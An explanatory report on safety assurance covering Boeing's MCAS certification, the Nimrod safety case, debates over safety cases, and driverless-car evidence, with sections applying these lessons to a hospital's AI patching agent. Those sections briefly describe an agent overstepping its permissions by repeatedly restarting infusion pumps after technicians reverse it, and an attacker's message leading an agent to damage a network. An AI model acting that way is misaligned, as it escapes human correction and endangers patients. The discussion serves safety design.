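The "hazardous" grade depended on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing assumed they would treat an unwanted activation as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they train for, and respond correctly within four seconds, taking one second to recognise the problem and three to act. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move it just over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

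Raising the limit made the pilots' reaction time matter much more. At 0.27 degrees per second, the first version would reach its limit of 0.6 degrees in just over two seconds, before the pilots were expected to do anything, so a slow pilot would face the same displacement as a quick one. The second version would take about nine seconds to reach its limit of 2.5 degrees, and every second of delay in that time would increase the displacement.

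Boeing had evidence that some pilots would be slow to respond to an unwanted stabiliser movement. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA about it, and the MAX's chief project engineer said he learned of it only while preparing for his interview with the committee in 2020.

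The joint review also found no studies supporting the pilot reaction times in the FAA's guidance, and traced the three-second figure back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took substantially longer to react, even when they expected the event. Test pilots also know which fault is coming and how to respond.

On the MAX, a bad angle-of-attack sensor triggered MCAS, set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and corrupted the displayed speed and altitude. Boeing's simulator tests of unwanted MCAS activation left out the stall warning and false readings, so they measured how fast pilots handled one problem, although the real failure would give them several.

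### Why repetition mattered

Pilots can move the stabiliser back with an electric switch on the control column. When they released the switch, MCAS reset. If the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again by a fixed amount, regardless of where the stabiliser already was.

Boeing concluded that several unwanted activations would be no worse than one because it assumed the crew would fully undo each before the next began. But MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in each activation, and nothing limited the total. If a pilot moved the stabiliser back by only one degree each time, each full activation would leave it 1.5 degrees further nose-down. After two, it would be three degrees out, more than MCAS was supposed to be able to move it. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that after two uncorrected activations the control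 column became too heavy to move.

Boeing's engineers came close to finding this problem. In June 2016 a test pilot reported that MCAS was counteracting his attempts to adjust the stabiliser, and one engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another wrote that a pilot trying to counter MCAS could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, but didn't think this was a safety issue. Those at a meeting on 22 June decided that no redesign was necessary.

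### What Boeing reassessed and what the FAA knew

Revision C of Boeing's MCAS software requirements covered only high speeds, revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The joint review found that the safety assessment stopped at revision C, and it found no documented analysis of risks or failures for any later revision. The certification plans did not describe the expansion to low speeds either.

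Boeing's reason was that high speed was the critical case. This had some basis, since a given stabiliser movement has more effect at high speed. But the new version could move the stabiliser four times as far, and could do so soon after take-off, when a crew has little height in which to recover.

Boeing missed the danger in another analysis because it considered only the worst case, in which one angle-of-attack sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. It had already graded this double failure as catastrophic, so it saw no need to update the analysis when it added MCAS. A false reading from just one sensor is much more likely, and MCAS had made that dangerous too.

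The certification rules left a similar gap. When a manufacturer updates an approved aircraft, it has to examine the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside both groups, even though a sensor fault now had a much worse consequence. The joint review recommended that manufacturers also examine the parts that can affect the changed ones.

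Boeing and the House committee disagree about how much the FAA knew. Boeing says it repeatedly told the FAA that MCAS now worked at low speed, and that FAA staff saw it operate during test flights. The committee accepts that some communications mentioned the wider speed range, but found that nobody drew particular attention to it. On 30 March 2016, about three hours after the scheduled start of the meeting that approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot did.

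The information that did reach the FAA was scattered across several documents and went to groups that had little contact with each other. The joint review concluded that FAA engineers could not have learned from the certification documents how MCAS was built, which signals it used or how far it had the authority to move the stabiliser.

### Approval by Boeing's own staff

The FAA, like most aviation authorities, lets some employees of manufacturers make approvals on its behalf. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. The FAA at first kept approval of the main safety documents covering MCAS, but later delegated that too. In January 2017 the FAA rejected one of these documents because it needed corrections, and at the same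 time gave Boeing the power to approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

A Boeing employee who approves a Boeing document for the FAA is a first-party assessor with some of the regulator's power. These employees are supposed to put the FAA's interests before the company's, and some did notice problems. One asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. At least four worked on or received the documents that recorded the ten-second reaction. The House committee found no indication that any of them told the FAA about that result, and no rule specifically required them to.

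Boeing's procedures made it harder for the employees to raise difficulties with the FAA. The employees first had to try to resolve a difficulty inside Boeing's unit, and had to give the unit a summary of any conversation with the FAA. The joint review also found signs of "undue pressure" on the employees.

Even so, the joint review wrote that "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA is sufficiently involved. In its view, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans independently, and more involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The second point is counterfactual, but it has some support. One way the FAA can examine a design closely is through official papers on unusual or difficult features. The MAX had 88 of these papers, and none was specifically about MCAS.

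A regulator that delegates needs good information to decide which questions to keep for itself. Much of the FAA's information about MCAS came from Boeing, which had a reason to make the system sound routine. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact", and they decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system that adjusted the stabiliser. Boeing says it repeatedly identified MCAS to the FAA by name and as new, which the House committee partly accepts. Auditors paid by an AI developer can face the same problem if the developer also decides what they see.

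After the first crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no breach of the rules. If the review was right, the rules allowed a company to expand a safety-critical function without a new safety assessment.

### The crashes and the redesign

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX left Bali with a miscalibrated replacement sensor, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta, but the captain's log entry did not mention that they had cut the power. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The earlier crew had recovered, but with the help of a pilot who was not busy flying.

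The FAA responded by ordering crews to follow a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It was still relying on pilots to contain the failure, and its order did not mention MCAS. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

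The MAX returned to service only after Boeing had limited what MCAS could do. The FAA (2020) describes these changes in its summary of the review:

- MCAS compares both sensors, so one false reading should no longer trigger it.
- It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and cannot act again until the angle has returned to a low value.
- It stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose with the column alone.

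With two sensors, a computer can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which sensor is right. The safe response is to do nothing, which does little harm if losing MCAS is only a minor failure, as Boeing had judged. Before the crashes, safety depended on pilots responding correctly within seconds. The third change, which matters most for the argument about pilots, was the FAA's requirement that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable stabiliser failure.

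This time the FAA kept every approval related to MCAS. More than 40 of its staff worked full-time on the review, which took over 60,000 hours. Boeing and the FAA also assessed the complete system and found another possible failure, in the flight-control computers, that would have required the pilots to act quickly. The failure was extremely unlikely, but Boeing added a monitor that detects and stops false stabiliser commands.

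The FAA also set up a Technical Advisory Board to review Boeing's changes. Its members had taken no part in the original certification, and several came from other US government agencies. The FAA says that it and Boeing adopted the board's recommendations. The board was independent of Boeing, but the FAA had created it and made the final decision. Regulators in other countries, who received the same data from Boeing, provided a further check by reaching their own conclusions.

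### Delegation and machine learning today

The FAA has since returned some authority to Boeing. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the FAA announced on 17 July that Boeing could again carry out the final safety checks on all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA had taken over these checks for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. They determine whether each finished aircraft is fit to fly and are separate from design approval, the process that failed with MCAS.

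The FAA returned the checks to Boeing gradually, much as Utah is doing with an AI that prescribes medicine. From September 2025, Boeing and government inspectors inspected aircraft in alternate weeks, and the FAA found that their results were similar. This evidence is useful, but it would have been stronger if both had inspected the same aircraft, because each could then have caught defects that the other missed.

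Regulators have moved more slowly on components that learn from data. Aircraft makers normally trace each requirement through the design to a test that verifies it, and the joint review criticised Boeing for being unable to do this for every requirement on the MAX. Machine learning makes this tracing much harder, as Adelard found in the nuclear case.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance favours gradual adoption, beginning where the risk is lower. It distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from models that continue to learn in service, because test results for a model that is still learning may soon be out of date. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency opened a consultation on its first proposed AI rules for aviation in November 2025. Both documents can guide manufacturers, but neither is a binding standard for certifying a learned component.

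### When an AI agent's permissions grow

An AI agent can gain authority much more easily than an aircraft can, since an administrator may only have to change a setting. Suppose assessors approved the hospital's patching agent for office computers, and the hospital now wants it to patch infusion pumps too. A wrong restart could then interrupt a patient's medication rather than someone's typing, though the change may look small because the model is the same and passed its tests.

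The hospital would have to reassess parts of the system that nobody has changed. An equipment inventory with a few errors may be good enough for tracking office computers. But once the agent uses the inventory to decide which pumps are idle, the inventory plays the same role as the single sensor on the MAX, and the hospital needs a second way to check, such as a signal from the pump itself.

Limits on single actions would not be enough either. An agent allowed to restart only one pump at a time can still restart twenty in a row. It may also try again each time a technician reverses its action, especially if it has been told to continue until every patch is installed. A safer design would cap the total number of restarts and treat a technician's reversal as an order to stop. On the MAX, the pilots' correction instead reset MCAS, which allowed it to activate again.

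If the hospital relies on technicians to catch mistakes, it should measure how long they take to catch one on an ordinary night, with other alarms sounding and no warning that a test is under way. It can then compare that time with how long a patient can safely go without the pump. If the technicians are too slow, the hospital needs a limit that works without them.

Giving an AI agent a new permission is harder to assess than giving MCAS more authority. Boeing's engineers could have calculated what 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement would do at each speed. The effects of permission to run code can't be calculated this way, because it lets an agent do many things that nobody has listed. Permissions can also be more dangerous together than separately. An agent that reads outside messages may do little harm, but if it can also run code, an attacker's message could lead it to damage the network.

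Repeating the whole assessment after every change would be slow and expensive, and developers would have a strong incentive to avoid it. One compromise, based on aviation's grades, is to set the depth of the reassessment by the worst harm that the new permission could cause. Someone outside the team that wants the permission should do the grading, since that team could otherwise escape a full review by calling the change minor.

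## The Nimrod safety case and an independent check that failed

Boeing made MCAS more powerful without redoing its safety assessment. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD), by contrast, had a new safety case for the Nimrod, an old reconnaissance aircraft, and an independent adviser had signed off the main work. On 2 September 2006, about eighteen months after the MOD finished the safety case, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

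The defence secretary appointed a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate the wider causes. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, notes that his inquiry had no statutory powers, was based on MOD premises and borrowed some of its staff from the MOD. Even so, his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), criticised ten people by name, half of them from the MOD.

### A fire hazard already on the list

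Pipes as hot as 400 degrees ran through the bottom of the Nimrod's fuselage. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling, collected in a bay that contained one of these pipes, and ignited. The crew could not reach the bay, and it had no fire suppression system. He had no doubt that the pipe ignited the fuel, but he could only rank the possible sources of the fuel by probability, because enemy action cut short the examination of the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared.

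The danger had built up over twenty years. Engineers fitted the original pipe in about 1969, connected an air-conditioning unit to it in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. From September 2002, regulations required military aircraft to have a safety case, which was meant to identify such hazards before they caused an accident. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun in April 2001. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books.

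BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases, so it was partly judging its own predecessors' work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE planned the job poorly and rushed it. BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "open", meaning that nobody had shown they were under control, and 30 per cent "unclassified". These figures overlap because some hazards had both labels. One of them was hazard H73, a fire started by the hot pipe.

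At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task properly. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how much it had left open or unclassified. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures, a milder description than Haddon-Cave's.

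The MOD's Nimrod project team was BAE's customer, and BAE's work needed its approval. The team put a fairly junior person in charge without enough supervision and did not read BAE's reports carefully. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the team signed off the work during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The team then rated H73, one of the hazards BAE had left for it to deal with, as "tolerable". In November 2004, four months before the team finished, a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

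QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser but never clarified what that role required. It sent someone poorly briefed to the critical handover meeting and later signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. The project team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. Unlike the FAA's engineers on the 737 MAX, QinetiQ could have found the problem by reading the reports. QinetiQ had not built the aircraft or written the safety case, but this independence was of no use because it did so little checking.

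Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. This is better supported than most claims about what would have happened, because BAE had already listed the hazard. But the MOD would still have had to act on the finding while its logistics organisation was trying to cut costs by 20 per cent.

### "Safe anyway"

The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave thought this assumption fatally undermined the work on the safety case. When everyone already believes an aircraft is safe, they treat the safety case as a record of that belief and an open hazard as unfinished paperwork.

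A long service record is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seems. If a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a particular kind of catastrophic fire, the formula for testing reactor software shows with 95 per cent confidence only that such fires occur less than about once in 100,000 hours. Civil aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is 10,000 times stricter.

The Nimrod had also changed during those 30 years. Flights before 1989 provide no evidence about fuel overflowing from the refuelling equipment, because engineers had not yet installed it. From the late 1990s the RAF flew the aircraft harder, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, while its age made maintenance more difficult. Even in the 1970s and 1980s, the fleet had fuel leaks that people had come to accept as normal.

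In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave described the same habit in other military safety cases. Their authors assessed old aircraft as originally designed and ignored wear. Some worked for outside consultancies and may never have seen the type of aircraft they assessed. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, had helped with its safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The people who maintained the aircraft every day could have told the authors about its leaks.

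### The objection to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method itself is at fault. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case narrowly as an argument for why a system is safe. The writer therefore begins with the conclusion and is prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports one's goal and to interpret it favourably. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, a set of lecture slides, she writes that there is "always a way to argue that something is safe" and always some evidence to support the argument. An honest author could thus write a persuasive case for a dangerous aircraft. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even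 impossible, to produce a safety case without this bias.

Leveson prefers to begin with the accident and look for ways it could happen. Her slides describe an assessment of a missile defence system by people who were not its advocates. The assessors looked for ways it could launch a missile by accident, and found so many that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as intended. This is Leveson's own account of a method she developed, but it suggests how much assessors can find when their job is to find danger.

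She also cites the Nimrod accident, and says the investigation placed primary responsibility for it on the use of safety cases. This overstates Haddon-Cave's findings, because he also blamed design flaws, budget cuts and years of reorganisation, and he wanted the MOD to keep safety cases. Confirmation bias explains only part of the failure. It better explains the project team's decision to rate the hazard as tolerable than it explains BAE's conduct. BAE's staff left H73 open, so they had not persuaded themselves that it was under control. They concealed the unfinished work by keeping quiet about it.

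Leveson (2014) argued on a mailing list for safety engineers that following a required process avoids confirmation bias, because the company doesn't select what to show the regulator. The 737 MAX is evidence against this, since Boeing worked under detailed certification rules and still chose which failures to analyse. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a reply on the list, says that some companies present the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to safety-case assessors. Its report of no systematic bias among the assessors is only one engineer's impression, but if the documents really are the same, certification and safety-case assessment may differ less than the debate suggests.

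### The review's remedies and the defenders' reply

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to make clear that they are about managing risk and do not assume safety. He defined a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable). Each type of aircraft would have one concise risk case throughout its life, backed by a single risk register. The armed forces or their regulator would write the risk case instead of contractors, and the people who fly and maintain the aircraft would have a major role. He also wanted an independent Military Airworthiness Authority to control the whole system.

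The new name probably matters least. The definition still requires confirmation, so an author can start from the conclusion as easily as before. Writing the case in-house should mean its authors know the aircraft, but if the regulator writes it, someone else has to check the regulator's work. In the nuclear industry, the operator makes the case and the regulator assesses it.

Few of the criticisms were new. Lord Cullen had reported many of them in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. The inquiry began publishing its findings in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod's safety case began. One witness, a former railway inspector, said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

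In 2017, Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly. Peter Wilkinson, who worked on Britain's offshore safety-case system after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, takes a similar view in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He describes the Nimrod case as "a seriously flawed safety case model" and says that mature systems already follow most of Leveson's recommendations. He thinks the remedy for confirmation bias is a capable regulator who challenges the document, and that Leveson pays too little attention to this. The Nimrod's safety case had no such regulator, and the team that accepted it belonged to the ministry that needed the aircraft to fly.

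If this defence is used to dismiss every failed safety case as bad practice, no accident could ever be evidence against the method. Settling the question would take evidence on how safety cases perform overall, including the bad ones.

### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

That evidence is weak, according to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins in *Safety Cases*. They work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the modern method, so the finding goes against their interests. They found little serious research on whether safety cases improve safety more than spending the same money in other ways. The main study of effectiveness, which NASA published in 2017, relied on existing literature and interviews. They describe reports of success on large projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes".

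Wilkinson quotes a more favourable 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that Britain's safety-case rules had improved how companies identify and control major hazards. Some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies questioned the cost. The review covered perceived benefits, which do not show that accidents fell.

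Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gave no source and that North Sea figures don't support her claim. But the figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case rules took effect, so they can't show whether the rules made a difference.

Major accidents are rare, which is part of the difficulty. Suppose 100 sites each have a one in 1,000 chance of a major accident every year, and safety cases would halve that chance. Over ten years, the chance that none of the sites has an accident is 37 per cent without safety cases and 61 per cent with them. A decade without accidents would therefore be very weak evidence that safety cases work. Industries also vary widely in how they develop safety cases, a further obstacle that *Ethical Assurance* (2021) cites from Sujan and Habli.

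Habli and colleagues suggest measuring something that happens more often, such as whether engineers understand the hazards better. They sketch a study of aircraft software that would compare a structured safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the industry's standard documentation, then follow safety events for five years. They are unsure whether industry would fund it. They also point out that most other safety activities have no better evidence behind them, so it is more useful to compare safety cases with the alternatives.

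For now, confidence in a safety case depends heavily on the people who review it. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, whose most common ways of gaining confidence were peer review, looking for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument) and comparison with checklists. Some researchers propose calculating a confidence score instead. According to *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, they usually support their formulas with an example that gives a plausible answer, and seldom with an experiment or a study of past cases.

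### Telling a working safety case from a paper one

An assessor can start by counting the open hazards, which takes no expertise in fuel systems and would have shown that the Nimrod safety case was unfinished. A low count is not enough, because a team can close a hazard just by relabelling it, as the MOD's team did with H73. The assessor should therefore ask who closed the worst hazards, and on what evidence. The assessor can also check incident records. If a duct ruptures and nobody reopens the related hazard, the safety case is probably not being used.

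The same check would work for the hospital's patching agent. Suppose its hazard list marks "agent restarts a pump in use" as "further work required". The hospital could still let the agent patch office computers, but should not give it access to the pumps until someone has done the work.

The assessor also needs access to the evidence that the safety case's authors used, including test records, and to the people who operate the system. A summary or slide presentation contains only what the authors chose to show. The assessor can test this access by asking for a result that the safety case does not cite and seeing whether the authors provide it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) warns that outside reviewers mostly arrive towards the end, and proposes that, from the start, authors look for defeaters and build counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe.

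Under UK government guidance for defence projects, a signature on a safety case report can mean different things. Someone who "agrees" the report states that, as far as they know, it fairly represents the situation. Someone who "endorses" it states that it meets policy and good practice, and someone who "authorises" it states that the organisation may issue it. An assessor who has not read the underlying reports has no basis for agreeing or endorsing, so a signed statement should specify which of the three the assessor means and list the documents they read.

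An assessor's freedom to withhold that signature depends partly on the contract. The authorising body can ask whether the fee depends on approval, whether the body would hear of a refusal directly, and whether the assessor has ever refused a client. It should also ask what the developer has promised customers. If an AI company has announced a launch date before the review begins, an assessor who finds a serious open hazard in the last week has to choose between signing and stopping the launch.

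## Driverless cars and the conditions they may drive in

Driverless taxis carry passengers only on certain roads and in certain conditions. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. A domain can specify road types, top speeds, weather, hours and a geographic area. For example, one car's domain might be the mapped streets of central Phoenix at up to 45 miles per hour, at any time of day, except in dense fog.

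The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation by how much a person still has to do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, describes the upper grades in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A Level 3 car drives itself in specified conditions but needs someone in the driving seat who can take over when prompted. A Level 4 car is also limited to specified conditions but doesn't need anyone ready to take over. A Level 5 car would drive itself in any conditions, but no one has built one. Every driverless car in service is therefore restricted to a set of conditions, called its domain, and an assessor has to examine what the car does when it reaches the limits of that domain.

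### Reaching the edge of the domain

A driverless car can easily check some limits on where and when it may drive, by comparing its position with a map or reading a clock. Weather limits are harder to check, because the car has to use its own sensors to estimate how far they can detect objects. Roadworks, a crash scene or a police officer directing traffic can be harder still, because they may have appeared after the map was made and the car has to recognise them with its sensors.

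A Level 4 car that is about to leave its domain must bring itself to a stable stop where it is unlikely to cause a crash. Engineers call this a minimal risk condition. The software has to notice the problem early enough, work out which sensors and controls still function, choose a place to stop, get there and call for help. Waymo's cars can also ask a remote worker about a confusing scene. According to Waymo (2025), the car stays in control throughout and does not rely solely on the answer.

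How early a driverless car must recognise a hazard depends on its speed. A car braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 21 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour and about 140 metres from 65. If it recognises a closed lane from 100 metres away, it can stop gently at city speeds but not at freeway speeds. A stationary car is also a greater danger on a freeway, where the traffic behind is moving fast and there may be no hard shoulder. Evidence that a car drives safely on city streets therefore doesn't show that it will do so on freeways.

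### The Cruise crash and what regulators heard

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

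Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor collision because it clears the lane. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car did not stay where it was. Stopping safely depended on the software correctly identifying the type of collision just when it was most likely to be wrong.

The next day, Cruise staff met officials from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued the company's permits, and played them a video. The DMV later said that it saw only the part up to the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it, because they intended the video to show it. Internet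 problems had probably stopped officials from seeing the dragging clearly. The firm did not find that staff had set out to deceive anyone, but it criticised their "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the crash. Cruise had also left the dragging out of written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, and in 2024 it paid the agency a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

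The technical fault was serious but repairable. The company's silence did more damage to its permit, because a regulator that relies on a company to report its own crashes can't safely leave that company's cars on the road once it stops trusting the reports. The FAA had depended on Boeing in the same way for information about MCAS. A regulator could reduce this dependence by requiring companies to send it the complete recording and sensor log of any crash that injures someone, before any meeting about the crash.

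### Arguing that a car is ready

A company that writes its own safety case could leave out anything inconvenient. The main standard meant to prevent this for driverless vehicles is UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, usually called UL 4600. Its first edition, published in April 2020, does not set a test that a car must pass. "We're not standardizing the product," Philip Koopman, the engineer who led its development, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

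UL 4600 instead requires a safety case and lists topics for the people writing it to consider. This partly answers Leveson's worry about confirmation bias, because the writers no longer choose every topic themselves. But UL calls its requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects engineers to add items that matter in their domain. A company working in Phoenix, for example, might add dust storms. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced that the third edition extended the standard to driverless lorries.

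Waymo has published an unusually detailed account of how it decides whether to approve a new release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that the company applies. Several concern whether engineers have done work such as analysing every hazard in scope, verifying the requirements and dealing with known bugs.

Other criteria concern how the car drives. For one, engineers test the software in conflicts that another road user starts and compare its responses with those of a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. For another, they use real and simulated driving to predict crashes per million miles and compare the result with a human crash rate. They also examine whether the car follows traffic rules, how it behaves around pedestrians and cyclists, the risk of rare crashes that could cause severe injuries, and whether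 it stops where it shouldn't. For cybersecurity, they rank each weakness by how difficult an attack would be and how much harm it could do.

The specialists responsible for each criterion report to a steering committee of senior staff, which makes a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board. The board approves the targets and makes the final decision. It can also approve a release with limits, such as excluding dense fog from the domain, starting with part of the fleet, capping total mileage, or allowing fewer miles in a city where the car's performance is less certain. These limits are useful because expected harm grows with exposure. If a fault causes one crash per million miles, a cap of 100,000 miles gives the fleet about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding such a crash while engineers look for early signs of trouble.

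Outsiders can't check the board's decisions from the paper, because Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets. They argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. They also give no criterion formal priority over the others, although they report that single events have blocked releases. This is a first-party assessment, because everyone in the chain of approval works for Waymo.

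Waymo has brought in one outside auditor, the German testing and certification company TÜV SÜD, which spent several months examining how Waymo manages its safety case and its remote assistance. TÜV SÜD read policies, interviewed staff and watched the remote workers over several days. In 2025 Waymo announced that both programmes followed an industry consortium's best practices, and that the safety-case programme also met the international standard ISO 15026-2. TÜV SÜD confirmed that Waymo has a sound procedure for building a safety case and follows it. No one established this for the Nimrod. However, Waymo's announcement included no outside verdict on whether the evidence justifies putting a particular release on a particular road.

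Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no agreed answer to that question. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), which asked engineers at several companies about testing, concludes that the most fundamental difficulty is deciding when the evidence is sufficient for release. None of the engineers reported a generally effective solution.

### What 271 million miles can prove

One way to test whether driverless cars are as safe as human drivers is to drive them a very long way and count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far, using the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as the human benchmark. The formula for testing reactor software, about 3 divided by the claimed failure rate, gives 275 million miles without a death for 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night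 at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same test against the human injury rate would need only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury.

It takes much longer to show that driverless cars are better than people. Kalra and Paddock estimate the number of miles, n, as:

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

Here H is the human death rate per mile and λ is the car's true rate. The number 1.645 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence, and 0.842 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a car that is 20 per cent safer than people, n is about 11 billion miles. For a car only 5 per cent safer, n is 215 billion miles, because the gap between the two rates is squared in the formula.

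By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

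The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had more than 1,000 over the same distance, a gap far too large to be chance. The human figure is partly an estimate, because police never hear of about a third of injury crashes and Waymo adjusts for this. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. IIHS researchers separately analysed about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, but they still needed Waymo's mileage, which it discloses voluntarily. Other companies don't disclose theirs, so nobody else can calculate their crash rates.

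The evidence on deaths is weaker. Although 271 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million, that minimum assumes that nobody dies. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but the death counts because human death rates also include crashes involving blameless drivers. With one death on the record, the minimum rises to about 435 million miles. Luck also matters a great deal at this scale. A fleet that was truly 80 per cent safer than the human benchmark would have only a 55 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

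Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths, so it offers indirect evidence. In simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it took the place of the driver who started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it took the place of the other driver. Together with the low rate of serious injuries, these results make a lower death rate likely, but they don't provide a figure that assessors can rely on.

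The mileage provides even less evidence about conditions in which the cars have hardly driven. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and none of its cities had appreciable snow. It also combines many software releases, because Waymo reasonably argues that separate counts would be too small to analyse. The Office for Nuclear Regulation would instead restart the count after each correction. Combining releases means that the 82 per cent mainly shows that Waymo's development process has produced safe software so far. The newest release could still have a fault that hardly affects the average.

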